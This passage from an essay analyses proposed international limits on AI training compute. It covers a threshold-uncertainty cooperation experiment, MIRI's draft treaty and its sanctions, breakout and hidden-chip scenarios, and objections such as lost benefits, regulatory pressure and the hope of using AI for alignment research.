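A short calculation gives the width at which cooperation should fail. Suppose everyone else buys enough to reach the top of the range. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and gives up €0.05, for a gain of €0.95. If the range is *w* chips wide, the missing chip adds 1/*w* to the chance of losing €15. Holding back therefore pays when:

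*0.95 > 15 ÷ w, or w > 15.8*

| Chips needed | Width of range | Result | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 groups were certain to avoid it, and the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | Every group suffered the loss | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | Every group suffered the loss | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | One group had a 7% chance of avoiding it, and the rest had none | 18% |

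Cooperation collapsed when the range widened only slightly, from 10 chips to 20. On this evidence, a treaty on AI looks hopeless, because the plausible danger points span many powers of ten.

The formula is less discouraging, because the dividing line rises with the size of the loss. The line of 15.8 is the loss divided by the net saving from cheating. If each player stood to lose €150, it would be about 158, and even the widest range in the experiment would be narrow enough. Countries that believed they faced extinction might therefore keep an agreement despite great uncertainty. Scher and colleagues rely on this when they argue that leaders would act if they understood the danger. But many leaders don't believe they face extinction, and a government gives less weight to a loss it thinks improbable.

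*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that players who face an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than players who face no threshold. But *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that cooperation suffered most when players didn't even know the threshold's probability distribution, which governments don't know for AI either. Players did better when some signalled early that they were willing to contribute.

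Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties that people impose, like the trade restrictions in the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A written limit on AI would support such penalties even if it were arbitrary, because a country could know exactly which training run would bring sanctions without anyone being able to say which one would cause a disaster. MIRI's draft includes sanctions and would deny AI chips to countries that did not join.

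### Benefits, pressure and cheating

The most obvious drawback of a buffer is losing the good that more capable AI might have done. MIRI concedes that a limit set too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table". Its draft allows exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, some of them above 10²⁴ FLOP. Existing models would stay in use, so people would lose only further improvements. How much that matters depends on what the missing models would have achieved, and estimates of that are no better than estimates of the danger.

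Scher and colleagues write that their plan would also give up the American lead in AI, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors.

A successful buffer would also look unnecessary, and each year without a catastrophe would encourage companies to argue that the limit was too strict. This happened with the safety factors for pressure vessels, but AI regulators would have no equivalent of burst tests to guide them. Governments might soon give in to this pressure. The commenter who compared MIRI's limits with existing law pointed out that the EU and the United States were already retreating from much milder rules.

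Countries that ignored the limit could get ahead of those that complied, and a lower limit would let them get further ahead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

A lower limit would also give inspectors longer to react. Suppose a country seized a monitored data centre with 100,000 H100s and ran them at half their top speed. It would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours. The other countries would have nearly eight months to stop it if danger began at 10²⁷ FLOP, but little more than two days if danger began at 10²⁵. Critics who think the draft is too lenient would destroy the chips, because a country that had to rebuild the industry might need a decade. MIRI chose to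 keep them so that people could go on using existing AI.

Hidden chips are harder to deal with. The draft lets people own up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, without monitoring. Sixteen chips would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A government that secretly combined 50 such sets would need about 15 days, though slow connections between the sites would lengthen that. MIRI admits that clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably. The buffer therefore has to cover chips that inspectors miss, and a factor of 50 in undetected chips would be a larger error than most of those in the tests of AI models.

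Inspectors could also measure training computation correctly and still misjudge the danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models have begun to improve by using more computation when they answer questions. Their limit on training doesn't cover that computation, though Aguirre's limit on computing speed would cover some of it.

### The case for safeguards instead

Some critics think limits on models target the wrong thing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules for advanced AI should often focus on a developer's procedures and activities. A company may handle dangerous research secrets badly or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, and a FLOP count would reveal neither problem. The paper still leaves room for requirements based on a model's properties within a broader set of rules.

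This is a sound objection to relying on FLOP alone. It is less persuasive against a ban, because good procedures help only if somebody knows which procedures would keep a superintelligence under control. MIRI's draft also regulates activities, including research.

starship006 holds, with some hesitation, that the conditions in *A Narrow Path* are costly and the measures needed to meet them would be unpopular. The second point may matter more than the first. Aguirre endorses *A Narrow Path* but expects it to need even more political will than his own plan.

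Others would rather strengthen society's defences, as people do with most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues reply that attackers may get a new capability before defenders are ready, and that some weapons, perhaps biological ones, may always be easier to use than to stop. They call it overwhelmingly likely that at least one such technology will appear. They offer little evidence for that confidence, although a single example would be enough to make their point.

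The ban also raises a worry about power, because a body run by two governments would track chips, approve training and question researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. Even if that is right, people living under either government would have reason to want limits on how inspectors use their powers. The draft proposes narrow authority and transparency but leaves much of the detail for later.

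The hardest objection comes from researchers who hope to use AI to make AI safe. OpenAI once had a team working towards this, and Anthropic's Alignment Science team still treats it as a major aim. If it works, a short pause might be enough, and a strict limit could forbid the systems that would solve the problem. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be both capable and trustworthy enough to help. Both sides are guessing whether AI will become useful for safety research well before it becomes dangerous. If it does, a large buffer would delay the solution. If the two come at about the same point, developers would have to take the risk to get the help.
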